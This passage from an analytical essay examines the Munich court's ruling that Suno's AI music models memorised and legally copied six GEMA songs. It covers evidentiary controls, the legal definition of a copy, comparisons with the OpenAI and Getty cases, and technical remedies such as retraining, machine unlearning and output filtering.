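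The refusal is easy to defend on the legal question and on the claims nobody had made, but harder to defend on whether outputs can prove memorisation. Researchers disagree on this technical question, and the court does not seem to have considered the criticism by Morris and colleagues. GEMA also had the burden of proof, so Suno only needed to raise enough doubt, not prove how the outputs had come about.

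On the other hand, Suno had full access to its model and could have run the relevant measurements without a court-appointed expert. If the measurements had shown that the original melodies were no more likely than hundreds of others, Suno would have had a strong reason to file them. The court could reasonably take into account that Suno filed no such results.

An expert would not have found a score hidden among the parameters, but could have measured how strongly the model favours the original music. The court itself mentioned such a method in paragraph 247, as an option for cases where the training data are unknown. It uses entropy and perplexity, which both measure a model's uncertainty. For a sequence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, perplexity is

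$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A value close to 1 means the model assigns almost all the probability to the token that actually comes next. This can be a sign of memorisation, but very predictable music also has a low perplexity.

Morris and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the same kind of data. If the model under test gives a sequence the probability $p$ and the reference model gives it a lower probability $p_0$, the memorised information in bits is

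$$\log_2 \frac{p}{p_0}$$

If $p$ were $2^{-20}$ and $p_0$ were $2^{-120}$, the model would hold 100 bits of information about that sequence beyond what the reference model could predict. Applying this to Suno would be difficult, because many token sequences sound like the same tune and a diffusion model does not work token by token. An expert might have to estimate the probabilities from large numbers of outputs.

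Alternatively, an expert could have trained classifiers on the model's internal activations, as *Ghost in the Encoder* does, to test whether the activations reveal the original melody before the model produces any sound. But as that study acknowledges, finding information inside a model does not establish what the model does with it. The expert would also have had to change the relevant activations and see whether the melody disappeared.

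Suno will probably make the refusal one of its main points if the case goes to appeal. Under section 529 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the Munich Higher Regional Court must generally accept the first court's findings of fact unless there are specific reasons to doubt that they are correct or complete.

### Controls that would have made the proof stronger

The most useful missing control is the same test on songs the model could not have learned. GEMA could have chosen songs first released after v4, with tunes about as simple as those of the six songs, and entered their lyrics, titles and genres. If none of 676 recordings had reproduced the right melody, the true rate of accidental matches would very probably be below about 0.44% per recording, assuming the recordings were independent. If several had, the court's inference would have been much weaker. As a collecting society, GEMA had plenty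 of new songs to choose from, and one month of Suno's $30 subscription covers 676 recordings.

Suno could have run the reverse experiment by training a second model without the six songs and all their cover versions, then entering GEMA's prompts. Counterfactual memorisation is researchers' term for the difference that a training example makes. Training another full-sized model would be expensive, and a smaller one may memorise less. Testing another company's generator would be cheaper, but the comparison would be useful only if the developer could show that it had not trained the generator on the songs. Even then, any difference might be due to the generator's design.

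A third control would test Suno's claim about syllables and stress. Someone could write new lyrics for "Daddy Cool" with the same syllable count and stresses but different sounds and meaning. If the model still produced the original melody, the rhythm of the words would explain more than the court allowed. If it produced the melody only with the original words, Suno's explanation would be very hard to maintain.

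Comparing the outputs with other songs would also have helped. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* does this to separate specific tunes from stock phrases. Only Suno could search its entire training data, but GEMA could have searched its own repertoire. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* notes that researchers have built melody-comparison models to detect plagiarism. These models could have screened all the recordings from GEMA's tests, including those it never filed.

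These controls would probably have made the least difference for a long chorus with an unusual melody, where memorisation is already by far the best explanation. They would have made more difference for passages that follow common patterns, because the judges had no measurement of how often a model not trained on the song would produce something similar.

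## Whether a song held in a model's parameters is a legal copy

LG München I found as a fact that Suno's v3.5 and v4 models had memorised the six songs. Whether a model that has memorised a song counts as a copy of it is a separate question of law, which the court addressed in paragraphs 262 to 279. It concluded that the memorised songs were reproductions under section 16 of the German Copyright Act.

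On appeal, a higher court can review the legal reasoning more freely than the findings of fact. Suno could therefore win on whether parameters can be a legal copy even if it loses the argument about memorisation.

### Fixation and perceptibility

Section 16 gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works. It implements Article 2 of the EU's InfoSoc Directive, which covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copying by any means and in any form. Neither provision defines a copy exactly, so German courts use a definition from the Federal Court of Justice, under which a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly.

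The formula has two conditions, fixation and perceptibility. Fixation means the work exists in some physical object, such as paper, vinyl or a memory chip. Perceptibility means people can see or hear the work through that object. Printed lyrics are directly perceptible, while the music on a record is indirectly perceptible, because listeners need a player.

The court found that Suno's model met both conditions. It based fixation on the parameters, which training had turned from random values into specific ones, and on the servers that physically hold them. It considered the songs perceptible because GEMA's six outputs showed that a person could hear them using a computer, Suno's generator and a simple prompt.

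A copy does not have to be identical to the original. The court gave the examples of a digitised version of an analogue work, an MP3 file and a reduced-size image. It added in paragraph 320 that any adaptation of a work is also a reproduction once it is fixed in physical form. GEMA's output for "Daddy Cool" has a simplified bass riff, so the model may well hold a simplified version of the song. That version can still be a copy under this rule if the original creative elements remain recognisable.

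The court took the decisive step in paragraph 269, where it held it sufficient that the statistical information from training enables the model to generate likely token sequences in which the songs are recognisable. The test of whether a song is fixed is therefore whether the model can produce it.

The ability to reproduce a song is not enough to make something a copy of it. A pianist who knows "Forever Young" by heart can play it on request, but copyright lawyers do not treat the pianist as a copy. A model's parameters differ from the pianist in that they are a file, which Suno can duplicate, send to a server in another country and run there without anyone learning the song again. The court did not discuss this comparison, but its emphasis on the servers suggests it would distinguish the parameters from the pianist in a similar way.

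### The comparisons with MP3 and JPEG files

Suno argued that its parameters hold only mathematical patterns and that exact passages of a recording cannot survive the conversion into tokens. In response, the Munich court pointed to the MP3 format, which discards the parts of a sound that people can hardly hear and stores the rest as compressed numbers. Citing *Copydan*, a 2015 case about levies on memory cards, the court noted that the EU Court of Justice still treats saving a song in this format as copying.

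This comparison works well against two of Suno's points. An MP3 file contains no sound either, only numbers that a decoder turns into sound, and it is a copy even though detail is missing. But an MP3 differs from a model in other ways:

- A decoder produces the same recording every time, and nobody has to type in the lyrics first.
- The encoder discards detail according to what people can hear. Training keeps whatever reduces the model's average error over millions of songs, so a chord can change in a way that any musician would notice.
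- An MP3 of "Rasputin" holds nothing except "Rasputin".

For the last of these differences, the court took another comparison from the legal scholars Pesch and Böhme. A standard JPEG stores a picture section by section, while a progressive JPEG first stores a rough version of the whole picture and then adds detail in several rounds. The information about any one part of the picture is therefore scattered through the file. The court reasoned that a song can likewise be scattered across many parameters, none of which would be protected individually.

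The comparison with a JPEG shows that a copy need not be stored in one place. But the comparison is limited, because all the numbers in a JPEG belong to one picture, while a model uses the same parameters for "Rasputin", "Atemlos" and millions of other songs.

A very small example shows that numbers can be shared in this way without losing what they store. Suppose that tune A consists of the notes 9 and 3, and tune B of the notes 7 and 5. The following table of four numbers stores both:

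$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 1 \\ 4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by the key $(1, 1)$ gives $(9, 3)$, which is tune A. Multiplying it by the key $(1, -1)$ gives $(7, 5)$, which is tune B. None of the four stored numbers is a note in either tune, and changing the 8 to a 9 would alter the first note of both. The tunes are not stored in separate places, but anyone with both keys can recover them exactly. Engineers call this an associative memory. A music generator is much more complicated, but the example shows that tunes can be stored even when they share parameters.

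The same example also supports a more careful version of Suno's objection. The key $(1, 2)$ gives $(10, 2)$, a tune that nobody stored. Every possible pair of notes has a key that produces it, and anyone who already knows the notes can calculate that key. Getting a tune out of the table is therefore evidence of storage only if the key did not already contain the tune.

OpenAI gave a real example of such a key in its own case against GEMA. Its lawyers set ChatGPT a riddle with 13 small tasks, such as calculating 6 times 6 and giving the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Strung together, the answers formed two lines from the lyrics of "Atemlos" and two from another song, "36 Grad". The words came from the riddle, whereas GEMA had simply asked for the lyrics of a named song.

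The requirement of a simple, open-ended prompt is therefore important for the legal question as well as the factual one.

### How likely the song has to be

Neither file format is a useful comparison for the probability that the model will reproduce a song. A damaged disc that plays only once in 176 attempts still contains its recording, but it plays nothing on the other 175. When Suno's generator doesn't reproduce the song, it produces a different one, because its developer wanted variety.

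One way to make sense of this is to measure how much of the melody the generator leaves to chance. If a melody appears with probability $p$, the amount left to chance is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Take the invented chorus from the discussion of coincidence, with two options at each of 29 steps, and suppose that both are equally likely for a model that has never encountered the song. That model leaves 29 bits to chance. A model that has learned the song leaves fewer:

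| Chance of the exact melody per output | Bits left to chance | Share of the 29 bits that the model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 93% |
| 1 in 176 | 7.5 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 54% |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.9 | 31% |
| 1 in 537 million | 29.0 | 0% |

In this example, a model with a success rate of 1 in 176 would hold about three quarters of the information needed to choose the right notes. A model can therefore contain most of a song even if retrieval rarely succeeds, which supports the court's conclusion.

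However, the table shows that storage is a matter of degree, while the court treated it as a yes-or-no question. The court's phrase "statistically likely token sequences" could mean that the song is more likely than not to appear, in which case a song that appears once in 176 attempts would fail the test. It could also mean that training made the song far more likely to appear. Only the second reading fits the result, but the court did not say so or specify how large the increase must be.

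The court wrote in paragraph 279 that probability could at most be relevant to the factual question of memorisation. That is reasonable, but the court did not ask for a success rate when it decided that question, so it set no threshold. This probably matters little for a long chorus that listeners immediately recognise, but it could matter a lot for a less famous song that appears once in a million outputs.

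### Suno's objections

Suno's main legal objection was that the parameters contain no separable object, and it supported this with a commissioned legal opinion. It argued that a copy requires a finished form of expression that people can identify precisely and objectively, whatever the context. It based this on decisions of the EU Court of Justice, above all *Levola Hengelo* (2018), in which a Dutch company claimed copyright in the taste of a cream cheese.

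The EU court rejected the claim to copyright in a taste because taste depends on the person eating and cannot be identified precisely enough to be a work. The Munich judges replied that this requirement determines whether something deserves copyright, not whether someone has copied it. They added that their case was about music, which the EU court had expressly described as precise enough. They also argued that if Suno were right, saving a picture as a JPEG would not be copying either.

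This reading of *Levola Hengelo* is convincing. The judges' additional claim in paragraph 271, that the songs in the model would meet Suno's standard anyway, is less so. They could precisely identify "Big in Japan" in the output, but nobody had identified anything in the parameters as that song.

Suno pointed out that an ordinary person cannot inspect the parameters and that no "parameter player" exists to play them as a record player plays a record. The court answered that Suno's own generator serves as that player. It reasoned that people only need to hear the song, or part of it, and do not need to perceive the individual numbers that encode it. In paragraph 278, the court also held that a copy would exist even if getting the song out took specialist knowledge or full access to the parameters.

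The court's general point is sound, since nobody can read a memory chip with the naked eye. But the court also wrote in paragraph 277 that users could make the songs audible "without difficulty". This is hard to reconcile with its later remark that a user might need up to 176 identical prompts for "Atemlos". The court would answer that difficult access affects whether a work is available to the public, not whether a copy exists.

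Suno also argued that a copy requires a stable, addressable state of storage from which people can retrieve the work as often as they like, regardless of context, and that a raised probability of a certain output is not enough. The court replied that this state exists in the model and that anyone with full access to the parameters could reach it repeatedly, regardless of context.

The first half of that reply is technically plausible. In the OpenAI case, LG München I explained that a program picks tokens using a list of random numbers, and that the same starting value, or seed, always produces the same list. If Suno kept the parameters, prompt and seed fixed and controlled the other sources of randomness, it should be able to generate the same song each time. Independence from context is more doubtful, because even an engineer with full access would need a prompt or other input to lead the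 model to "Atemlos" instead of another song.

The court added that the law does not require repeatability. Section 16(2) mentions devices for the "repeatable" playing of images and sounds, but lawmakers introduced it in 1965 to extend the right, by making clear that records, tapes and films count as copies.

***FAPL/Murphy***, the 2011 satellite decoder case that Suno cited against reasoning from an output back to the model, also matters for the definition of a copy. A decoder holds only brief fragments of a broadcast at any moment and constantly overwrites them. The EU court held that such fragments can be a reproduction if, taken together, they contain elements of the author's own creation.

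On this point the decision seems to help GEMA more than Suno. It allows a court to consider scattered pieces together, even if the copy they form is very short-lived. The Munich judges noted that a model's parameters, unlike the contents of a decoder, stay in place. Suno could reply that each fragment in the decoder was a piece of the broadcast, while a single parameter is not a piece of any song. The court would have to answer that with the JPEG comparison.

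### Why the servers in Germany mattered

Courts apply the copyright law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, so German law covers copying in Germany and American law covers copying in the United States. Without copying in Germany, GEMA could not have relied on section 16 against the model itself.

Storing the model on edge servers in Germany was that act. The court's finding of fixation also depended on the servers, because they are the physical objects that it found to contain the songs.

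The court's explanation is not entirely clear about when the copying took place. In paragraph 241 it assigned the copying to the training phase, which took place in America. But the German copy must have been made later, when the finished parameters reached the edge servers, and the injunction accordingly prohibits storage in Germany. If the court is right, every transfer of the model to another server makes a new copy of all six songs. By the same logic, each person who saves a downloadable model would copy any songs held in its parameters.

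On 7 April 2026, Suno told the court that it no longer kept any model weights on servers in Germany. The court disregarded this because Suno had raised it too late. It would not have been enough anyway, because German law presumes that someone who has infringed once will do so again, even if they have stopped. To remove that presumption, the infringer has to sign a binding undertaking to pay a penalty for any further breach, which Suno had not done.

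Suno might now be able to comply with the ban on storing the songs in Germany by moving the model abroad. That alone would not satisfy the court's other bans, which prohibit Suno from offering the model to the public in Germany and from copying or communicating the infringing outputs there.

### The OpenAI judgment

The court had developed almost all of this reasoning eight months earlier, in GEMA's case against OpenAI. On 11 November 2025, LG München I found that the language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", whose tune it later found in Suno's models. Either judgment could still be overturned.

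In paragraphs 176 to 190 of the OpenAI judgment, the court applied the same two conditions and made the same comparisons to MP3 and JPEG files. Whole passages reappear in the Suno judgment with "lyrics" changed to "musical works". The court also wrote in the OpenAI judgment that it could leave open how memorisation works in detail. Describing the models as reflecting learned relationships between words would not change its conclusion, because the models contained the lyrics in a form that people could reproduce.

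The evidence in the two cases was different, however. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of a named song, with its online search switched off or unused, and received whole verses and choruses that they could compare with the original word by word. With Suno, GEMA supplied all the lyrics and had to establish that the music had come from the model. Inferring from the output that the model contains the work is therefore easier in the OpenAI case.

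GEMA also filed more outputs against OpenAI, including further examples for all nine lyrics, produced with several differently worded questions. The court could therefore say that the lyrics would meet a requirement of repeatable retrieval if the law imposed one. It could not rely on this in the Suno case, where GEMA filed one output per song. If a higher court decided that a copy must be repeatably retrievable, the OpenAI judgment might be upheld on this point, but the Suno judgment would be at risk.

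### Getty Images v Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite result. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

Where the training took place also mattered in Getty's case against Stability AI. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty withdrew a key part of its claim during the trial after admitting it had no evidence of training in the UK. Getty was left with secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an infringing copy that someone else may have made. Getty argued that creating the model's parameters would have infringed its copyright if done in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

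The judge accepted that an "article" in the British statute can be intangible, according to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, so a developer cannot avoid liability merely because its model is software. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy or contain one. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* summarises her conclusion that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce any of Getty's works. In her view, copying that took place while Stability AI was making the model was not enough.

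*Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary by the Irish law firm William Fry, points out that Getty never claimed the model was a copy of the photographs or stored them. The judge therefore had no reason to decide whether the parameters contained particular photographs by comparing them with outputs, as the Munich judges had done with the songs.

| | GEMA v Suno | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
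|---|---|---|---|
| Works | six compositions | nine song lyrics | photographs |
| Did the claimant argue that the model stores them? | yes | yes | no |
| Outputs used to prove storage | one per song | several per lyric | none |
| Main claim against the model | storing copies in Germany | storing copies in Germany | dealing in an infringing copy in the UK |
| Is the model a copy? | yes | yes | no |

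Most of the difference between the rulings therefore comes from what the claimants argued and the evidence they filed. The two courts are closer on the law than their results suggest, because both asked whether the works were in the model and treated the answer as decisive. An English judge who had made the Munich court's findings about "Rasputin" might well have called Suno's model an infringing copy. But she would first have had to decide whether a raised probability of producing a song amounts to storing it, a question *Getty* does not answer.

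The Getty judgment also does not establish that image models never store pictures. The court found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's works, but nobody in the case claimed that it did. Because Stable Diffusion has produced a near-copy of a photo of Ann Graham Lotz, developers cannot safely rely on the finding as a general description of the technology.

### Where scholars disagree

German legal scholars were arguing about this before either Munich case. LG München I acknowledged the dispute in paragraph 240 and suggested that it arises partly because writers assume different facts. This is fair, since a writer who thinks that models learn only general patterns will deny that they are copies.

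The court cited several writers in support of its view, including Wandtke, who recognised as early as 2019 that models could interfere with the reproduction right. Pesch and Böhme, who also supplied the JPEG comparison, argue that a copy exists even if only someone with full access to the parameters could extract the work. Von Welser considers it irrelevant that the work exists only as probability values.

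Sesing-Wagenpfeil describes memorisation as a path that training has marked strongly enough to capture the protected structure of a work. This is probably the best description of what happens in a music generator. It also means that a path can be too weak to count as memorisation, whereas the court's own test makes no allowance for degree.

Cooper and Grimmelmann reach a similar conclusion under US law, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, with or without a machine. This definition is very close to the German formula. In their view, a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, even if the developer blocks every output that would reveal it.

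Other scholars can accept that a model has memorised a song and still doubt that the model is a copy. The court cited Raue's commentary on the Copyright Act for the view that a work is not perceptible if extracting it requires special knowledge or full access to the parameters. On that view, a model could contain a song without being a copy of it. That argument would not have helped Suno, because GEMA's testers had used the ordinary website, but it could matter for a developer whose filters reliably stop users from getting the song.

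A different doubt rests on the argument that EU case law requires a clearly delimited work inside the model. LG München I cited Leistner and Antoine in connection with this argument in the OpenAI judgment. On that view, even a perfectly retrievable song might not be a copy if it shares all its parameters with other songs. But the four numbers in the associative memory preserve both tunes completely, and it would be odd if storing a second tune in the same table meant that the table no longer held a copy of the first.

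When a model has memorised protected parts of a composition and ordinary users can hear them, the court's conclusion seems better than the view of Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, who want to separate memorisation from copyright altogether. They are right, though, that a model could memorise something unprotected, such as the folk tune in "Rasputin". Songs that a model has retained only faintly are harder cases.

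### What the higher courts could change

Bavaria's official database lists OpenAI's appeal under the number 6 U 3662/25 e, without a decision date. The appeal directly raises the question of whether a song can be fixed in a model's parameters. A ruling that parameters cannot be a copy would remove the basis for the same finding against Suno.

The English appeal concerns a different question, whether an "infringing copy" must involve an actual copy. Getty argues that it need not. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. According to Tobitt, the judge saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

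The court could rule for or against Getty without deciding whether a memorised song is a copy. If Getty wins, a model could infringe copyright in the UK without having memorised anything, which would go well beyond the Munich judgments. If Getty loses, claimants could still try to prove that a model contains their works.

The EU Court of Justice could settle this question for Germany, because the Munich court was interpreting an EU directive. The Munich court defined a copy using EU decisions made between 2009 and 2022, none of which is about AI models. An AI case has since reached the EU court. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable if answers from its chatbot Gemini infringe copyright in news articles. The adviser's opinion does not bind the judges.

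The case is very probably *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian court also asked whether training a chatbot's model is reproduction. Even a clear answer might not settle the dispute between GEMA and Suno. Training can involve copying works into a dataset without leaving any of them in the finished model, so the EU court could rule on copying during training without deciding whether the model itself contains a copy. The Munich Higher Regional Court could ask the EU court directly whether parameters that can reproduce a work are a copy under Article 2. If either German case reached the Federal Court of Justice, that court would normally have to ask the question, unless it considered the answer obvious.

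## What it would take to remove a memorised song

The injunction bans storing the six songs in a model's parameters in Germany, and it separately bans outputs like the ones GEMA filed. The two bans call for different remedies. If Suno blocked every version of "Daddy Cool" before it reached a user, the parameters would not change, and the court would still consider them a copy.

Under the judgment, the technical difficulty of preventing memorisation does not excuse it. A German copyright exception permits certain copies made for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information such as patterns. LG München I held that this exception can cover copies a developer makes while preparing a training dataset, but not songs that end up in the finished model, because those copies serve no further analysis. In paragraph 304, the court added that if developers cannot yet prevent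 memorisation, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. Read literally, this would also exclude training on songs the model never memorises, which seems broader than the case required.

### The safeguards Suno cited

Suno said in paragraph 73 that a lyric filter reliably stops users from entering copyrighted lyrics word for word. According to Suno, the generator also restricts artist names, audio uploads and producer tags, the short signatures that some producers put on their tracks. It added that rights holders can report suspicious outputs through a takedown procedure, and that the terms of use forbid users from entering protected material or generating infringing songs.

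GEMA replied in paragraph 37 that these safeguards were not yet in place when it sued in January 2025, and that they address only regurgitation. Its tests support the point about timing, at least for the lyric filter, since the generator accepted the complete lyrics of all six songs. The Reddit complaint about a new error message dates from February 2025, a few weeks after GEMA sued.

GEMA is also right that the safeguards do not affect memorisation. A lyric filter screens prompts and a takedown removes an existing recording, so neither changes the model's parameters. They can still make infringing outputs much rarer, which matters for the ban on outputs. But a lyric filter does not check the music, which is the subject of GEMA's claim, and *Bob's Confetti* found close musical matches on Suno after the company had introduced such a filter.

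### Removing duplicates before training

Deduplication means searching the training data for repeated items and keeping only one of each. Since repetition probably encourages memorisation, this should make the model less likely to retain any particular song. For music, the result depends on what the developer counts as a duplicate:

- **Identical files** are easy to find, because software can calculate a short code from each file and compare the codes.
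- **The same recording in different files**, such as an official video and a fan's upload of it, requires an acoustic fingerprint, a summary of the sound that survives compression and small edits.
- **The same composition in different recordings** requires software that recognises cover versions.

Deduplication that removes only identical files could still leave dozens of performances of "Atemlos" in the training data. Even perfect deduplication leaves one version, so it can reduce the risk of memorisation but not eliminate it. It also has to happen before training, so it cannot fix v3.5 or v4, which are already trained.

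The best-known evidence on removing duplicates comes from text, where Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that language models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised passages about ten times less often. Duplicates in text are usually identical or nearly so, whereas two covers of a song share little beyond the composition and the words. It is therefore uncertain whether removing covers would reduce memorisation of melodies nearly as much.

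### Retraining without the songs

The most reliable way for Suno to remove the six songs is to train a new model from random parameters, leaving every version of them out of the training data. This makes it much easier to argue that the songs are gone, because a model cannot have memorised a tune that was not in its training data. Training the old model further on other music would not be enough, because parts of the songs might survive.

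The hard part is making sure that it never did. Suppose that a dataset contains 40 versions of "Forever Young" and that software finds each one with a probability of 95%. On average, two versions would remain. If the software's misses are independent of each other, the chance that it finds all 40 is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

A model would be less likely to memorise a song if one or two versions remained in the training data than if 40 did, but Suno could not say that the song was absent from training. The developer also has to check material that does not look like a recording of the song. For instance, a new model trained on songs that an old one generated could learn the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" from a near-copy among them.

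### Machine unlearning

Unlearning tries to avoid the cost of a full training run by changing an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The four-number table that stored two tunes shows both why this is possible and why it is difficult. In that table,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 1 \\ 4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the key $(1,1)$ retrieves tune A and the key $(1,-1)$ retrieves tune B. To erase only tune A, an engineer has to change all four numbers:

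$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & -3.5 \\ 2.5 & -2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key for tune A now gives $(0,0)$, while the key for tune B still gives $(7,5)$. This works perfectly because the engineer knows both keys and they do not overlap. A music generator has learned from millions of songs whose words, chords and melodies overlap heavily, and nobody has a list of its keys.

An early attempt on a music model was not encouraging. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried two methods of removing roughly 500 pieces of music from the smallest version of MusicGen, a model that generates music from text descriptions. The pieces came from Pond5, a stock-music library that had supplied part of MusicGen's training data.

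One method was gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error $L$, and gradient ascent reverses the sign of the change for the music the model should forget:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(x^f, y^f)$$

Here, $x^f$ is the description of a piece, $y^f$ is the music, and $\eta$ is the step size. The other method, random labelling, pairs each description with unrelated music and trains the model on these pairs.

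The researchers used a separate collection, MusicCaps, to check what the model had kept. Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) measures how far the generated sound is from real recordings. CLAP is used here to measure how well the music fits its text description.

| Music tested | Measure | Original model | Gradient ascent | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces to forget | FAD (lower is better) | 3.334 | 3.866 | 3.875 |
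| Pieces to forget | CLAP (higher is better) | 0.349 | 0.351 | 0.320 |
| Other music | FAD (lower is better) | 4.905 | 9.458 | 9.933 |
| Other music | CLAP (higher is better) | 0.280 | 0.226 | 0.239 |

Successful unlearning would have made the scores much worse for the pieces to forget and left the scores for other music unchanged. Instead, FAD rose by about 16% for the pieces to forget and roughly doubled for other music. Gradient ascent also failed to weaken the link between the descriptions and the music it was meant to remove. Kim and colleagues stopped after 10,000 training steps with gradient ascent and 1,000 with random labelling, because further training ruined the model.

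The comparison is a little unfair to the methods, since MusicGen had never trained on MusicCaps and may have been more fragile on that dataset. A more serious limitation for GEMA's purposes is that neither score measures whether the model can still produce a particular melody. A model could play "Rasputin" with worse sound and appear to have forgotten it. Random labelling might also teach Suno's model to respond to the lyrics of "Rasputin" with other music, while a different prompt could still produce the tune.

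These were preliminary results for two basic methods on a small model without lyrics, so they do not show that unlearning a song is impossible. Unlearning six songs may also be easier than unlearning 500. But Suno could not cite this experiment as evidence that unlearning had removed a song from its model.

### Checking outputs against a catalogue

Output matching doesn't change the model. It compares each generated recording with a catalogue of protected music and withholds the recording if it is too similar to a protected work. This could prevent many infringing outputs if the software compares melodies and other composed elements, as GEMA's claim requires. An ordinary acoustic fingerprint identifies a particular recording, so it would probably miss a new performance of "Big in Japan" by an artificial singer.

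Suno uses matching technology. AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI music, reports that Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, named Audible Magic, Musixmatch and ACRCloud as companies that help it screen content. It is unclear whether this screening covers the melody of every generated song. Suno has also committed to watermarking, which can help identify a recording as AI-generated but does not stop Suno's models from copying a tune.

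The software's threshold is hard to set because infringing songs may be rare. Suppose a generator makes a million songs a day and 100 of them reproduce a protected melody. Software that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 95 copies and about 1,000 non-infringing songs. Raising the threshold would block fewer non-infringing songs but miss more copies. These numbers are invented, but any service of this size would face the same trade-off.

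A check that runs only on finished songs would also come too late under the court's reasoning. Suno's users can start listening before a song is finished, and the court held in paragraph 397 that storing an output on German edge servers during generation is already copying. Suno deletes these files after a few minutes, but that did not bring them under the copyright exception for temporary copies. The exception covers only copies without economic significance of their own, and the fast playback has economic value for the company. Suno would have to check the music as the model generates it, or delay playback and keep the unchecked version off German servers.

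### How anyone could verify the removal

If Suno announced that it had removed "Atemlos", GEMA could repeat its old test. But a blocked prompt would not show whether the song was still in the model's parameters, because a prompt filter would block it either way. If Suno filtered outputs instead, outsiders could not tell whether the model had failed to produce the song or the filter had withheld it.

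Even without filters, a series of failures can only put a limit on how often the song appears. If $n$ independent outputs contain no match, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Testers would need 526 recordings without a match to rule out a rate of 1 in 176, more than the roughly 352 that GEMA's "Atemlos" prompts would have produced. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million recordings, which would cost around $45,000 at the subscription price of $30 for 2,000 songs. The result would apply only to the prompt and settings the testers used, because a model might reproduce a song with one style label but not with another.

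An expert with access to the model could run a much better test by turning the filters off and measuring how likely the model still is to produce the original melodies. The ideal comparison for an unlearned model is a second model trained without the songs. If unlearning had worked, both should be about equally unlikely to produce "Rasputin".

The expert could also train both models a little further and see whether the song returns sooner in the unlearned one. A song that returns easily was probably suppressed rather than removed. Hu and colleagues (2024) brought back supposedly unlearned content in language models with a small amount of additional training, and comparable evidence for music would be useful.

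For a retrained model, the training records are better evidence than the outputs. An independent auditor could search them for the six compositions, including covers, live versions and generated songs, and check that the released model was trained on that dataset. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is unlikely to list every cover of "Daddy Cool". *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Brody said the new models' training data differed from the old but declined to give specifics.

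This lack of access could become a problem for GEMA, which would have to prove the breach if it asked the court to fine Suno for storing the songs in a newer model. The method that worked against v3.5 and v4 depended on entering the original lyrics, which Suno now tries to block. Better safeguards reduce infringing outputs but also make it harder to find out whether the songs are still in the model.

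### What Suno has done since the ruling

Suno launched a new generation of models, v6, on 9 September 2026, 40 days after the judgment. *Introducing v6* (2026), a statement by its chief executive, Shulman, announced a main model, a less predictable version called v6-wild and a smaller free one called v6-mini. It also said that Suno would retire all its previous models, including v3.5 and v4, and that it now screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno still blocks direct requests to imitate a known artist or song.

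Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno had agreed to the retirement in its settlement with Warner in November 2025. It was not a response to the Munich court. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* describes the retirement as permanent, but retiring a model takes it out of service and does not necessarily delete it. Suno probably has to keep the old parameters as evidence, because parties to American lawsuits must preserve relevant material. Keeping them would not breach the ban on storage as long as the files stay outside Germany.

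In theory, v6 is the remedy most likely to work. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) quotes Brody as saying that Suno trained it "entirely from scratch" on different data, with none from Universal or Sony. The data came from licensing partners and users. Suno describes the user data as users' preferences between the two versions of a song, not uploaded audio.

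This account makes it less likely that v6 contains the six songs, but does not rule it out. Sony owns Boney M.'s catalogue, so leaving out Sony's data would exclude the original recordings of "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", but not other companies' cover versions. Warner's label WEA released both Alphaville songs in 1984, so Warner could have supplied the originals. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026) reports that Warner chose specific recordings for the training data, but no public list of them seems to exist. It is also unclear whether the preference data included songs generated by the old models.

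The court made findings only about v3.5 and v4. German injunctions also cover later acts that are essentially the same, so the ban would probably apply to v6 if GEMA could prove that v6 contained one of the songs. Training a new model from scratch does not help if that model memorises the same tune from a licensed recording.

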